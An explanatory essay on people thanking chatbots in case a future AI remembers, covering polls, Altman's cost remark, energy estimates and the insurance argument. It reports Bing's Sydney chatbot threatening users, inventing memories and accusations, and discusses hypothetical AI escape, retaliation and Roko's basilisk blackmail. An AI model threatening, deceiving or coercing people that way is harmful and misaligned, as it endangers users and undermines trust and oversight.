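# Saying please to chatbots in case a future AI remembers

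## The joke, its history and how many people mean it

Many people write "please" and "thank you" to chatbots, and some joke that they do it because the machines will take over one day and it can't hurt to be on record as polite. The joke has a few standard forms. People address the future ruler directly ("remember I was polite"), share a picture of a robot freeing the human who once thanked ChatGPT, or admit to the habit and add "just in case". The joke was circulating within weeks of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. By April 2025 it was familiar enough that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played along with it while estimating how much his users' politeness cost the company.

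The joke rests on an argument that people can also make seriously. This insurance argument holds that being polite to today's chatbots is worth the tiny effort because a powerful future AI might reward politeness or punish its absence. Many people tell the joke without believing the argument, and a few believe the argument without finding it funny, so it matters which one a given poll or remark is about.

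A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict, and so produce, language. The model processes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, so "please" adds about one token to a request. The text a model learns from, called training data, can include records of earlier conversations, which gives the word "remember" in the joke a slight basis in fact.

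### From overlords to Sydney

The joke is older than chatbots. In a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons*, a newsreader who thinks giant ants are about to conquer the Earth welcomes "our new insect overlords" on air and offers to help them. In 2011 Ken Jennings, who was losing the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to IBM's computer Watson, wrote the same line under his final answer, with "computer" in place of "insect". Both jokes are funny because the speaker surrenders so quickly. In the chatbot version, the speaker also tries to win favor with a future ruler, but only by saying "please".

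Some parents, meanwhile, complained that children who barked commands at Siri and Alexa were becoming less respectful in general. In 2018 Google responded with "Pretty Please", a voice assistant feature that encouraged children to ask nicely, according to Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*. Amazon released its own version the same year, "Magic Word", which acknowledged a child's "please" or "thank you", the analyst Ben Wood explains in TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*. The worry in 2018 was that children would start ordering people around too, not that the assistants might one day think badly of them.

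Saying please in case a future AI remembers became a running joke with ChatGPT. Scientific American describes the joke as being nice to the chatbot or else being "toast" in the uprising, and quotes a December 2022 post on X in which a user wrote that anyone leaving out the pleasantries had "clearly never seen a sci-fi movie". The reference to film is typical, since people who make the joke are putting themselves into a plot they already know, in which a computer becomes conscious.

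Then, in February 2023, Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine Bing, and for about a week the plot looked less fictional. The chatbot, which users came to know as Sydney, was supposed to help people search the web, but it insulted and threatened some of them. The blogger thezvi collected the cases in *AI #1* as they came in. When a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, the chatbot argued with him about what year it was and told him, "You have not been a good user." When an Associated Press reporter pressed it about its mistakes, it compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed there was evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. The philosopher Seth Lazar recorded it threatening him and then deleting the message.

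The case closest to the joke involved Marvin von Hagen, who had published the chatbot's confidential rules on Twitter. Sydney, which could search the web, found his posts. Its replies called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and ranked its rules above not harming him. Sydney had apparently looked up how a person had treated it and held it against him, which is what people who say please just in case imagine a future AI doing.

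The episode gives the premise little support. Sydney had no memory of past conversations. When a user named Adam tested it, it claimed that it always remembered him and that he was its favourite, and it produced summaries of chats at Halloween, Veterans Day and Christmas, all from before he could have talked to it. Its information about von Hagen came from a web search. Ordinary manners did not offer much protection either, since the *Avatar* user had only wanted to find a cinema. Thezvi also cautioned against taking such outputs too seriously when a user explicitly asks a system how it feels and the system is predicting the next token. Microsoft limited users to five messages per conversation and fifty a day, and the threats mostly stopped. But many people had now seen a chatbot behave as if it bore a grudge, and some users of LessWrong, a forum where much of the evidence first came together,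 seriously debated the insurance argument for part of that year.

The memes that followed are gentler. One has a cheerful robot and the caption "A robot freeing me during the uprising because I thanked ChatGPT". A Canadian who runs an office bingo game sent it to her colleagues, and her commentary on Apolitical, a network for public servants, is a good example of how people half-believe the idea. She found the meme reassuring, but then reasoned that an AI that took over would not care about anyone's kindness, though it might go through the logs and list the people who had caused errors and extra work. She asked Microsoft's Copilot, which replied that it kept no moral scorecard and that, if there were a list, it would not be in charge of it. She rated her chances of rescue at 50/50 and announced plans to sell T-shirts and buy a remote cabin, "just in case". It is hard to tell from this whether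 she means it, and she would probably find it hard to say herself. Pollsters have had to ask people the same question in a short, multiple-choice form.

### Where the 12% comes from

Articles about the joke often report that 12% of people are polite to AI because they fear a robot uprising. The figure comes from a December 2024 survey of 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom, run by Future, the publisher of TechRadar and Tom's Guide.

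The 12% who are polite to AI in case of an uprising are a share of all AI users, including those who aren't polite. TechRadar reports that 67% of Americans who use AI said they were polite to it. Of these, 82% said they did it because it is nice to say please and thank you, and the other 18% said they did it in case there is ever an uprising, which is 12% of all American users (0.67 × 0.18 = 0.12). In Britain, 71% of users were polite and 17% of those gave the uprising as their reason, which is also 12% (0.71 × 0.17 = 0.12).

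GovTech's *How many people are polite to AI* wrongly reports that 12% of *polite* users gave the uprising answer. It also says 82% of them are simply being nice, which leaves 6% with no motive. The correct figure for the uprising answer among polite users is 18%. TechRadar's own summary is also imprecise, because it says 12% "of respondents" when only about half the respondents use AI. If the 510 Americans are the whole sample, about 6% of them gave the uprising answer.

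It is unclear from TechRadar's article whether the 510 Americans surveyed were all AI users. If only 51% were, that leaves about 260 users, of whom 67%, or 174, were polite, and 18% of those is 31. The American half of a statistic repeated around the world may therefore rest on 31 people. If Future counted only AI users in the 510, the number would be about 61. With a base of 260, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

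The bigger problem is the choice of answers. "Nice" and "uprising" add up to 100% of polite users in both countries, which would be unlikely if people had given their own reasons. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* divides the same survey's respondents into four groups that also add up to 100%: 55% are consistently polite, 12% are polite for fear of the uprising, 20% skip politeness for efficiency and 13% see no need for it. Most likely, Future asked one question with four possible answers, two of them polite. If so, respondents who say please out of habit or to get better results had to choose "nice", and anyone who wanted to joke could choose "uprising".

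Future's own magazines disagreed about how seriously respondents meant the answer. Tom's Guide called the fear "tongue-in-cheek" and the response "clearly playful", while TechRadar said that for 12% "it really is the case". The published results don't favour either reading. Tom's Guide also reports that the share choosing the uprising answer fell from 18% in the previous round three months earlier, but with groups of this size, a six-point drop is near the limit of what chance alone would produce.

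About one AI user in eight in that sample picked the uprising as a reason. It is safest to treat this as a rough ceiling on how many users there believe in it, because the figure includes anyone who was joking.

### Habit, belief and the satnav

In June 2024 Talker Research, an American polling company, had come closer to asking about the belief itself. It found that 39% of 2,000 Americans think our past behaviour toward AI, Alexa, Siri and robots in general will one day be "taken into account somehow". That figure may overstate how many people expect a future AI to judge them, because "somehow" also covers a company keeping notes on rude customers, which is already possible. The sample also calls for some caution, because Talker recruits through opt-in panels and online offers that reward people with points worth a little money, and it did not weight the results to match the population.

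Talker also asked respondents who use manners with machines why they do, and they hardly mentioned the future. Of this group, 68% answered "it's just my way" and 29% felt that everyone deserves manners, human or not. It seems that people can believe machines are keeping track of how they are treated and still say please for the same reason they say it to other people.

A poll for the greeting-card company Moonpig points the same way. IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026) reports that, among 1,500 British adults, 23% thank tools such as ChatGPT, 26% thank assistants such as Siri, and 27% thank their car's navigation system. Few people are likely to thank a satnav out of fear of a future AI, yet at least as many thank it as thank ChatGPT, so habit probably explains most of the thanks.

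People may also be polite to get better answers, a motive that Future's respondents could not choose. Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (July 2025) found that 36% of British adults thought polite language made a helpful answer more likely, while 49% thought it made no difference. Only 13% agreed that AI can feel emotion, but 67% of those to whom the question applied said they were always or sometimes polite, so most of the polite respondents must not have agreed that AI can feel emotion.

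Estimates of how many people are polite to chatbots depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an informal online poll by Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, cited by Scientific American, nearly half of respondents said they were often polite to ChatGPT and about 16% said they "just give orders". In June and July 2025, the polling company YouGov asked more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries how often they said please or thank you. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* reports that 43% said they did so regularly, 18% always and 17% never, while more than 40% in the United States rarely or never did. The American figure seems to conflict with Future's finding, seven months earlier, that 67% of American users were polite. But someone who says please a quarter of the time could truthfully answer yes when asked whether they are polite,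 and still have to choose "rarely" on a frequency scale.

People disagree more about what they *ought* to do. YouGov's *Do you think people should be polite to AI chatbots* (2025) put that question to 3,516 American adults on 30 April 2025, in the weeks after Altman's remark, and the most popular answer drew 46%. In Britain, the share of people who say they are polite to AI has barely changed. *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) reported a figure in November 2026 that is within a few points of what Ipsos and Future found there, and some Britons now say they apologise to the software too.

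### What people type

All of these numbers describe what people say about themselves. A study from Stanford University has looked at what they write, and the picture is very different. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations drawn at random from the consumer version of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect privacy the researchers never saw the conversations. A language model read each one and gave it a label for the user's tone:

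| Tone | What the label means | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Terse commands, no softening, no acknowledgement of the answers | 81.5% |
| Neutral | Matter-of-fact, without the usual markers of politeness | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedged requests or expressions of appreciation | 5.6% |
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending, hostile or demeaning | 0.9% |
| Deferential | Excessively polite or apologetic | 0.4% |

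About 6% of conversations were polite or more than polite, although about two-thirds of users call themselves polite. Part of the gap arises because the surveys count people while the study counts conversations. Someone who is polite now and then can count as polite in a survey even if most of their conversations are blunt. In another Talker Research poll, of 2,000 American office workers who use AI, 86% said in 2026 that they say please and thank you to it, but only 27% said they do so every time.

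That cannot be the whole explanation. If 27% of users were polite every time, and they used chatbots about as much as everyone else, at least 27% of conversations should come out polite. Even YouGov's 18% who "always" say it would produce three times what the Stanford team found. Some of the remaining difference may come from who was talking, since the polls cover smart speakers and all sorts of chatbots, and Claude's users may be brisker than most. Some may come from the labelling. Each conversation gets one label for its overall tone, so a long string of commands with a single "please" could easily be labelled blunt. The labels were also only lightly checked. For each trait they measured, Shao and colleagues compared the model's labels with their own on ten public conversations, found 56% agreement at first, and reworded the instructions until the two matched on those ten. Some of the difference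 is surely also due to people overstating their good manners to pollsters.

*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) counted polite words message by message in more than 200,000 English conversations from 2023. Users seldom opened with thanks, and when they did thank the chatbot, it was typically in their last message. "Please" became much more common after the chatbot's first reply, then declined again. The paper conjectures that people begin by addressing a machine, read an answer that sounds human, and start using the manners they would use with a person. People who leave as soon as they have their answer don't thank the chatbot, though they may well think of themselves as people who do.

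The figures for rudeness show the same mismatch. A third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, according to a survey reported in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, November 2026), while fewer than one in a hundred of the Claude conversations counted as rude. The two figures are compatible because the survey counts people who have been rude even once, while the other figure counts individual conversations.

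This pattern fits poorly with the insurance argument. Someone who seriously expected a future AI to read the transcripts would have a reason to be polite in all of them, especially the short, irritable ones where people tend to forget their manners. Hardly any conversations show that kind of effort. Most seem to come from people who say please when it comes naturally and give an AI uprising as the reason when someone asks.

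## Sam Altman's remark and what politeness costs

On 15 April 2025 the X user @tomieinlove wondered how much money OpenAI had lost "in electricity costs" because people say "please" and "thank you" to its models. Sam Altman replied the next day, "tens of millions of dollars well spent--you never know". Latin Times (2025) reproduced both posts, which make up the whole exchange. Altman didn't explain how he got the number or what period it covers, so it could be for a year or for the whole time since ChatGPT's release.

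By "you never know", Altman could have been making the joke about an AI uprising, or he could have been expressing doubt about whether AI has experiences, in which case the courtesy is for the chatbot's sake rather than ours. Tech Economy couldn't tell if he was being "flippant or philosophical". The philosopher Evan Arnet, in *Should You Thank Your AI?* (2025), thought Altman might simply be recommending good manners, but might also have less ordinary reasons. The joke seems likelier, since it was already so familiar.

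### How the joke became a statistic

Some reporters treated the number as part of the joke. eWeek wrote that Altman was "likely joking about the cost", and TechFinitive's *Even if saying “please” to ChatGPT costs tens of millions of dollars* advised readers not to make too much of it. Many others reported it as a disclosure. FOX 35 Orlando's *Saying ‘please’ and ‘thank you’ to ChatGPT is costing OpenAI millions* said Altman "revealed" the cost, and TRT World's *Saying ‘Thank you’ to ChatGPT burns through millions* said he "broke the news". Nearly a year later, Toback (2026) still described him as "confirming" it in *The Cost of Courtesy*, a Duke University blog post.

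Altman didn't say what period his figure covered, so writers supplied their own. The headline of Techzim's *The Price of Politeness in the Age of AI* (2025) put it at tens of millions per year. Austin County News Online reported millions each month, and Akopian, in *What politeness teaches ChatGPT*, reported millions each day. Xataka On's *Being Friendly to ChatGPT Isn’t Cheap* treated the sum as a running total, which fits the question best, since @tomieinlove had asked what OpenAI "has lost".

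By September 2026, the invented detail that the cost is annual had appeared in a linguistics paper. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) attributes to Altman a full quoted sentence saying that politeness costs OpenAI "tens of millions annually". His post contains no such sentence. The paper cites an August 2025 article on the website AllAboutAI.

In a sample of ChatGPT prompts from 2025, Šekrst and Karlić found polite wording in about one request in ten. They suggest that the "futuristic caution" Altman hinted at in his joke is a lasting motive for a minority of users. But the prompts don't show why people wrote "please", and habit would also explain the rate.

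### A "please" and a "thank you" are different costs

A "please" adds about one token to a request that the model has to process anyway. A "thank you" sent on its own is a new message, so the model has to process the conversation up to that point and then generate a reply, usually some version of "you're welcome", one token at a time.

Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, measured how much energy a model uses to read a conversation that ends in thanks and how much it uses to write a reply. For *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) took 10,000 conversations from a public dataset, ended each with a "thank you" and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They ran every conversation ten times with the reply cut off after one token, so that most of the energy went into reading, and ten times with a reply of up to 256 tokens.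 They then subtracted the first result from the second to get the energy used for writing.

Answering a "thank you" took 0.245 watt-hours on average, enough to run a 5-watt LED bulb for about three minutes. The graphics chip used 0.202 of that, though the amount varied widely because long conversations and wordy replies use more energy. Each token the model read added only about 0.00006 watt-hours, while each token it wrote added about 0.002, about 35 times as much. On these figures, a "thank you" message uses more than 3,000 times as much energy as a "please".

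All the pleases typed into ChatGPT therefore cost very little. People sent it 2.627 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), a summary of a large study of ChatGPT use. Šekrst and Karlić found polite wording in 10.9% of requests that year. If the same share of ChatGPT messages contained one polite token each, reading those tokens would take about 17 kilowatt-hours a day at the rate Delavande and colleagues measured. That much electricity costs less than two dollars at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. ChatGPT runs on much bigger models, but even at a hundred times the energy per token, the electricity would cost around $63,000 a year.

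Techzim's estimate of millions of dollars assumes that each extra token costs $0.00001 to $0.00003, which is far too high for a "please". Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) reports that companies running Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, charged an average of $3.50 per million output tokens, or $0.0000035 each. A "please" is input, which the model only has to process, not generate.

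The measurement for "thank you" is harder to apply to ChatGPT. Delavande and colleagues ran one request at a time, while commercial services process many together. An earlier post on the same work, Hugging Face's *Saying Thank You to a LLM Isn't Free* (2025), estimates that this can cut the energy per request by a factor of 10 to 15. Epoch AI adds that a service doesn't have to process a long input again with every new message, whereas the experiment resubmitted the whole conversation. Larger models, however, use more energy. A model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) used up to three or four times as much as the one with 8 billion, and the post's guess is that the largest commercial models might need 1 to 5 watt-hours.

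### Could thanks cost tens of millions?

The most useful estimate for ChatGPT, published by Epoch AI in February 2025, is about 0.3 watt-hours per message. It assumes a 500-token answer that takes one second on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, drawing about 1,050 watts including its share of the data centre's power. Later figures are similar. Altman put the average query at 0.34 watt-hours in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, and IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 Microsoft Research study with a median of 0.31.

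At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, 0.3 watt-hours of electricity costs $0.00003. Electricity is only part of what a message costs OpenAI, which also has to buy or rent chips. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, so one second of its time costs about $0.0006. The table rounds this up to $0.001 to allow for other expenses, and compares both costs with $10 million a year, the least that "tens of millions" could mean.

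| | Electricity only | Full computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one message | $0.00003 | $0.001 |
| Extra messages needed for $10 million a year | 330 billion | 10 billion |
| The same, per day | 900 million | 27 million |
| Share of all ChatGPT messages in June 2025 | 35% | 1% |

Far fewer than 35% of messages are thanks. Šekrst and Karlić counted purely social prompts, such as greetings, thanks and goodbyes, and found 23 in a sample of 1,000 from 2023 and 16 in 1,000 from 2025. These counts are small and come from conversations that users chose to share publicly, so the true share could easily be double or half that. OpenAI provides a safer upper limit, having classed 11% of messages as "Expressing", meaning that the user was neither asking for anything nor getting a task done. Most of these involve personal reflection, exploration or play. Even if all of them were thanks, the electricity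 would cost only about $3 million a year.

As a literal estimate of electricity costs, Altman's figure is far too high. If thanks and greetings make up 1.6% of messages, the power for them costs roughly $460,000 a year, and less than $8 million even at Hugging Face's highest guess of 5 watt-hours per reply. Even if the electricity price doubled to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, reaching Altman's figure would take 450 million thank-yous a day. At his own estimate of 0.34 watt-hours per reply, answering every message sent to ChatGPT used about $33 million of electricity a year at the volume of June 2025.

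The sum is not much more plausible as a running total. ChatGPT received 451 million messages a day in June 2024. At that rate, it would have needed two years to receive 330 billion messages of any kind, and it was less than two and a half years old when Altman replied.

Altman's figure is less absurd if it covers the full cost of computing. If 1.6% of messages are social and each costs $0.001, they cost OpenAI about $15 million a year. That estimate is generous. At $0.0006 a message, the total falls to around $9 million, and Epoch AI's cost assumes a page-long answer, while most replies to a "thank you" are presumably much shorter. A few million dollars a year, or less, seems more likely than tens of millions. Altman may have had internal figures that would change this, but nothing in his post suggests he looked anything up.

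### What it costs one user, and the environment

Articles about Altman's remark often included alarming figures for energy and water use. FOX 35 Orlando reported that one interaction with a chatbot can use up to 0.14 kilowatt-hours. The blogger hauntsaninja, in *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, had already criticised that figure, which the Washington Post had used for a 100-word email. It is 175 times what OpenAI's researchers estimated for GPT-3, a model from 2020, and hauntsaninja argues that even the GPT-3 estimate is much too high for newer models. A rough check supports the criticism. At 0.14 kilowatt-hours each, the billion messages a day ChatGPT was receiving around the start of 2025 would have needed almost six gigawatts of continuous power. Epoch AI estimated that they needed 12.5 megawatts.

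TRT World claimed that the reply "You are welcome" takes 40 to 50 millilitres of cooling water. The same article gives 1,408 millilitres for a 100-word email, or about 42 millilitres for three words, so someone probably calculated the reply's figure from the email's by word count. Altman's blog post gives about a third of a millilitre for an average query, less than a hundredth of TRT World's figure. He published no method for his water and energy numbers. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the energy figure but noted that it left a lot out. Fortune (2026) points out that the figure predates GPT-5 and that consumption depends on the task.

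More recent numbers are still small. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot's answer to a 100-word message takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A microwave uses more than that in ten seconds. Sending five separate thank-yous a day would use about 1.1 kilowatt-hours a year, while the average American household uses 29 kilowatt-hours a day. At American electricity prices, the year of thank-yous would cost about 20 cents, which the company running the chatbot pays.

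Together, all users' thanks use a noticeable but not large amount of electricity. At Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 watt-hours per message, 1.6% of ChatGPT's messages in June 2025 would use as much electricity as about 430 American homes. The other 98.4% would use some sixty times as much, so nearly all of the environmental impact of chatbots comes from people's questions and tasks. The kind of request also affects electricity use far more than its wording does. The Microsoft study that IntuitionLabs cites estimates that a long answer with step-by-step reasoning uses 3.91 watt-hours, about as much as a dozen ordinary replies. Epoch AI estimated that giving ChatGPT a 200-page document to read could take almost 40 watt-hours, enough for more than 130 thank-yous.

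People who want to be polite and still save energy can put "thanks" at the start of their next request. It then adds a token or two, as "please" does, and the model doesn't have to write a separate reply.

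## Would a future AI reward politeness? The argument and Roko's basilisk

The insurance argument treats politeness as a bet, which is worth taking if

p × (g − h) × B > c

Here p is the chance that a powerful AI arises in your lifetime and can link you to your old chats. If that happens, g is the chance that it treats you better because you were polite, and h is the chance that it treats you worse for the same reason. B is the size of the gain or loss, and c is the effort of being polite.

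Ten courtesies a day at one second each take about an hour a year. Suppose the AI decides whether you live another 40 years, or about 350,000 hours. The hour is then worthwhile if p × (g − h) is more than about 3 in a million. If there is a 1% chance that such an AI arises and can find your chats, politeness only has to raise your chance of getting those 40 years by about 0.03 percentage points.

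This is the argument at its strongest. Calling the scenario unlikely doesn't refute it, because even a very unlikely scenario could meet the threshold of 3 in a million. But the result depends heavily on the stakes. If the AI's favour were worth only one good week, or 168 hours, p × (g − h) would have to be about 0.6%, some 2,000 times higher. The terms g and h count only cases in which manners make the difference, so an AI that kills everyone or is kind to everyone adds nothing to either.

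### Could it know who said please?

To know, an AI would need some record, and chats leave several kinds.

A chatbot can use earlier messages in the same conversation, but not those from past conversations unless the company has added a memory feature. ChatGPT got one in April 2024, and at first it mainly saved what users told it to remember. Since April 2025 it has also built up memories in the background from past chats, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) announced a much more capable version. Its examples are a user's camera equipment, vegetarian diet and trip to Singapore. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the feature does not keep every detail of every conversation, and a record of how often you say please would not help it recommend camera accessories. You can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about you, although the answer may be incomplete.

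The companies' own records are more complete. The table shows the 2026 rules for personal accounts, taken from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Chatbot | How long an ordinary chat lasts | What can last longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Chats that OpenAI has already separated from the account, or needs for security or legal reasons |
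| Claude | As long as Anthropic reasonably needs it, or up to 30 days after the user deletes it | Chats used for training, without the user's identity (5 years); chats flagged for breaking the rules (2 years) and their safety scores (7 years); feedback (5 years) |
| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Chats that human reviewers have read, disconnected from the account (3 years) |

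Courts can override these rules. In 2025 an order in the New York Times's lawsuit made OpenAI keep deleted chats for several months.

Most of these periods are too short to matter to an AI that arrives decades from now. The main exception is an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, which is kept until someone deletes it. An AI could read it if the AI's owners had access to OpenAI's servers and shared it, or if the AI broke in. So the records the joke depends on may well exist. But anyone who regrets being rude to ChatGPT can delete the chat, which is quicker than saying please for a year and doesn't depend on whether the AI values politeness.

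Chats can also become training data. Training uses the text to adjust the model's parameters, and a single conversation changes them only very slightly. It does not normally give the model a file on each user that it can look up later. Deleting a conversation does not remove its influence from models Anthropic has already trained, but a later AI could not normally use that influence to work out who had said please.

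Public posts are much easier to find, and they often come with a name. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, assumes that any AI trying to improve itself will read what people have written about AI. The paper therefore addresses such an AI directly and gives it some 40 pages of reasons why killing humanity would not be in its interest. If Turchin is right, a future AI is more likely to see a joke on X about being polite to the future overlords than the politeness itself, and the joke also reveals the motive. bert1 (2025) noticed this problem in *Should we be polite to AIs?*, a post on a philosophy forum. bert1 admitted to thanking chatbots in case they become conscious and remember, worried that they would read the post and think the kindness was fake, and then assured them that it was real.

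### Would it care?

During the Sydney episode in early 2023, a LessWrong user confessed to typing tweets that criticised Bing's chatbot and then deleting them, for fear of angering it or giving some future AI a reason to retaliate. The user also thought this fear was irrational. They argued that an aligned AI, whose goals match what people want, would have no reason to punish anyone for discussing the dangers of AI, and that a powerful enough misaligned AI would doom everyone, whatever they had typed. One commenter agreed that the chatbot's critics would be no worse off than everyone else.

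Another commenter asked why a misaligned AI would have to kill everybody, suggesting that it might act unpredictably or spare the groups of admirers that chatbots were already attracting. This is a fair point, and with a threshold of 3 in a million, even a remote chance of selective treatment could still make politeness a worthwhile bet. But even if an AI spared its devoted followers, that would give little reason to expect it to spare people who had merely said please.

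One commenter also objected to appeasement on moral grounds, saying they would refuse to pray to God out of fear, even if God and hell were real, and felt the same about placating a chatbot. thezvi worried, more practically, that people try to placate whatever may become powerful, often in ways that give it more power. This concern applies to the deleted tweets, because AI companies have less reason to fix their products if critics keep quiet, but hardly to saying "please", which gives a chatbot no power.

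A second LessWrong discussion from the same period, about manners toward digital assistants, contains a better version of the worry. One user had shared a conversation in which a fictional AI asked for its freedom and the user refused. Another warned that a real AI might escape one day and visit that user. The first user answered that the rule is not to open a cage that may hold a monster. The other replied that it is also smart not to tease the monster for no reason, in case someone else opens the cage and "it remembers your face".

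This is a good argument against taunting an AI, but a much weaker one for saying please to it. People usually hold grudges over things that someone did to them, and leaving out a "please" hardly counts as doing something. Most users also leave it out, judging by the Stanford study of Claude conversations, which found plenty of bluntness but hardly any rudeness. An AI that punished bluntness, and not just rudeness, would therefore have to punish most of its users. Someone who is already civil has little to gain from extra courtesies.

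An AI might also reward people out of gratitude. In Newsweek, the transhumanist writer Zoltan Istvan argues, as a wager, that humanity should give advanced robots rights and kindness because a godlike AI might protect its compassionate creators or even grant them eternal happiness. But Istvan's wager is about how humanity as a whole treats AI. If the AI rewards the whole species, rude people benefit too, and one person's manners make almost no difference.

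The commenter who would not pray out of fear had a different reason for being kind. Today's conversations may become training data for the first conscious AIs, so the commenter compared chatbots to babies, who will not remember how people treated them but are still shaped by it. This view doesn't require an AI to identify anyone. It also offers no personal protection, because everyone would share the benefit of a better-natured AI, and one user's chats are a tiny part of its training data.

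### Pascal's wager and the AI that hates flattery

Arnet compares politeness toward AI to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a 17th-century mathematician, argued that people should believe in God because they would give up little and could gain something infinite. An infinite gain multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so it doesn't matter how unlikely God's existence is. The probability does matter for politeness, because the worst an AI could do is "merely very bad", in Arnet's words, and more likely concerns can outweigh it. Arnet concludes that there is probably no compelling argument of this kind for saying please, because the probabilities are tiny and the words would have little effect.

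The bet can still make sense with finite stakes, since the calculation above used them and came out at 3 in a million. But politeness then has to be weighed against other uses of the same hour. If the aim is to live another 40 years, spending an hour a year testing smoke alarms might well help more.

Leben's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020) sets out the standard objections to Pascal's wager, some of which don't apply to politeness. One is that people can't make themselves believe in God just because they would benefit, but they can type "please" without believing anything. Another is that it's unclear what an infinite gain means, but 350,000 hours is finite. The argument for politeness still faces the objection that there are many possible gods, and some might punish people for believing in the wrong one.

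There are many possible AIs too. One might appreciate courtesy, while another might despise flattery or see self-interested politeness as dishonest. An AI that cared about efficiency might resent having to answer thank-yous. One LessWrong user already leaves pleasantries out of requests to image generators, reasoning that every extra word affects the picture and that it would be rude to distract them.

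Leben considers a wager with much higher stakes. AI might destroy humanity, but humanity might also die out because it lacked an AI that could have saved it. If both losses are infinite and plausible, they cancel out, and the decision depends on the ordinary benefits of AI. Finite risks of different sizes only partly cancel, so the formula subtracts h from g.

Turchin answers the same objection by arguing that the possibilities on each side are often unequal. One reason to think g is larger than h for politeness is that language models learn from human writing, in which people generally respond better to courtesy than to its absence. But a small change in the estimates can reverse the answer. Suppose p is 1%, g is 0.2% and h is 0.1%. The expected gain is then 3.5 hours of life for one hour of politeness. If g is 0.1% and h is 0.2%, the expected loss is 3.5 hours, plus the hour spent being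 polite. Nobody can estimate how an unknown future AI will respond to politeness to within a tenth of a percentage point, so nobody knows whether g − h is positive.

### Roko's basilisk

People who joke about being polite to AI sometimes bring up Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, a forum user named Roko proposed it in July 2010. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and the name fits because just hearing the argument supposedly puts you in danger.

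The AI that Roko imagined was meant to be good. It would want what is best for humanity, so it would want to exist as early as possible. Some people in 2010 might give all their disposable income to reducing threats to humanity's survival if they could foresee that the AI would punish anyone who knew about those threats and gave less. Roko argued that the AI might therefore commit itself to the punishment, and that it would mainly target people who had thought about the argument, because they could have predicted its behaviour.

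By the time the AI exists, people have either donated or not, and punishing them can't change that. Roko tried to get around this problem with a theory developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. The theory deals with puzzles like the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each. If both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, recommends it.

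But suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. The copy will do whatever you do, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and you should cooperate. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory takes this kind of link between choices into account, even though neither choice causes the other.

Roko applied the idea to a person today and a future AI. If you could predict the AI's reasoning exactly, it would be as if a copy of its program were already running in your head. Your decision to donate and its decision to punish would be linked, like the choices of the two copies. The AI could then influence you before it existed by being the kind of AI that carries out its threats.

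Roko thought the argument showed that nobody should build an AI of this kind, not that anyone should obey it, as Rob Bensinger pointed out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. The ban made the basilisk famous, and many outsiders assumed that LessWrong's users believed in it, although most of those who commented had rejected it. Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but was angry that Roko had believed the idea could get its readers tortured and had promptly published it.

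The standard reply is that once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing people for the past. Timeless decision theory does not easily make the threat credible, because the AI's decision to punish is linked to people's earlier decisions only if they can predict the AI in great detail. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. Without that knowledge, the AI does best if people believe the threat and it then doesn't carry it out. People can also adopt a firm policy of never giving in to blackmail, which leaves a blackmailer with no reason to threaten them.

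The many-gods objection applies here as well. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later LessWrong post that takes the threat seriously, discusses the user Interstice's suggestion that many possible AIs would compete for influence over us, and that some would punish people for obeying their rivals. The post replies that AIs able to make threats across time should also be able to reach agreements with one another. Even if they could, people today could not find out what the AIs had agreed.

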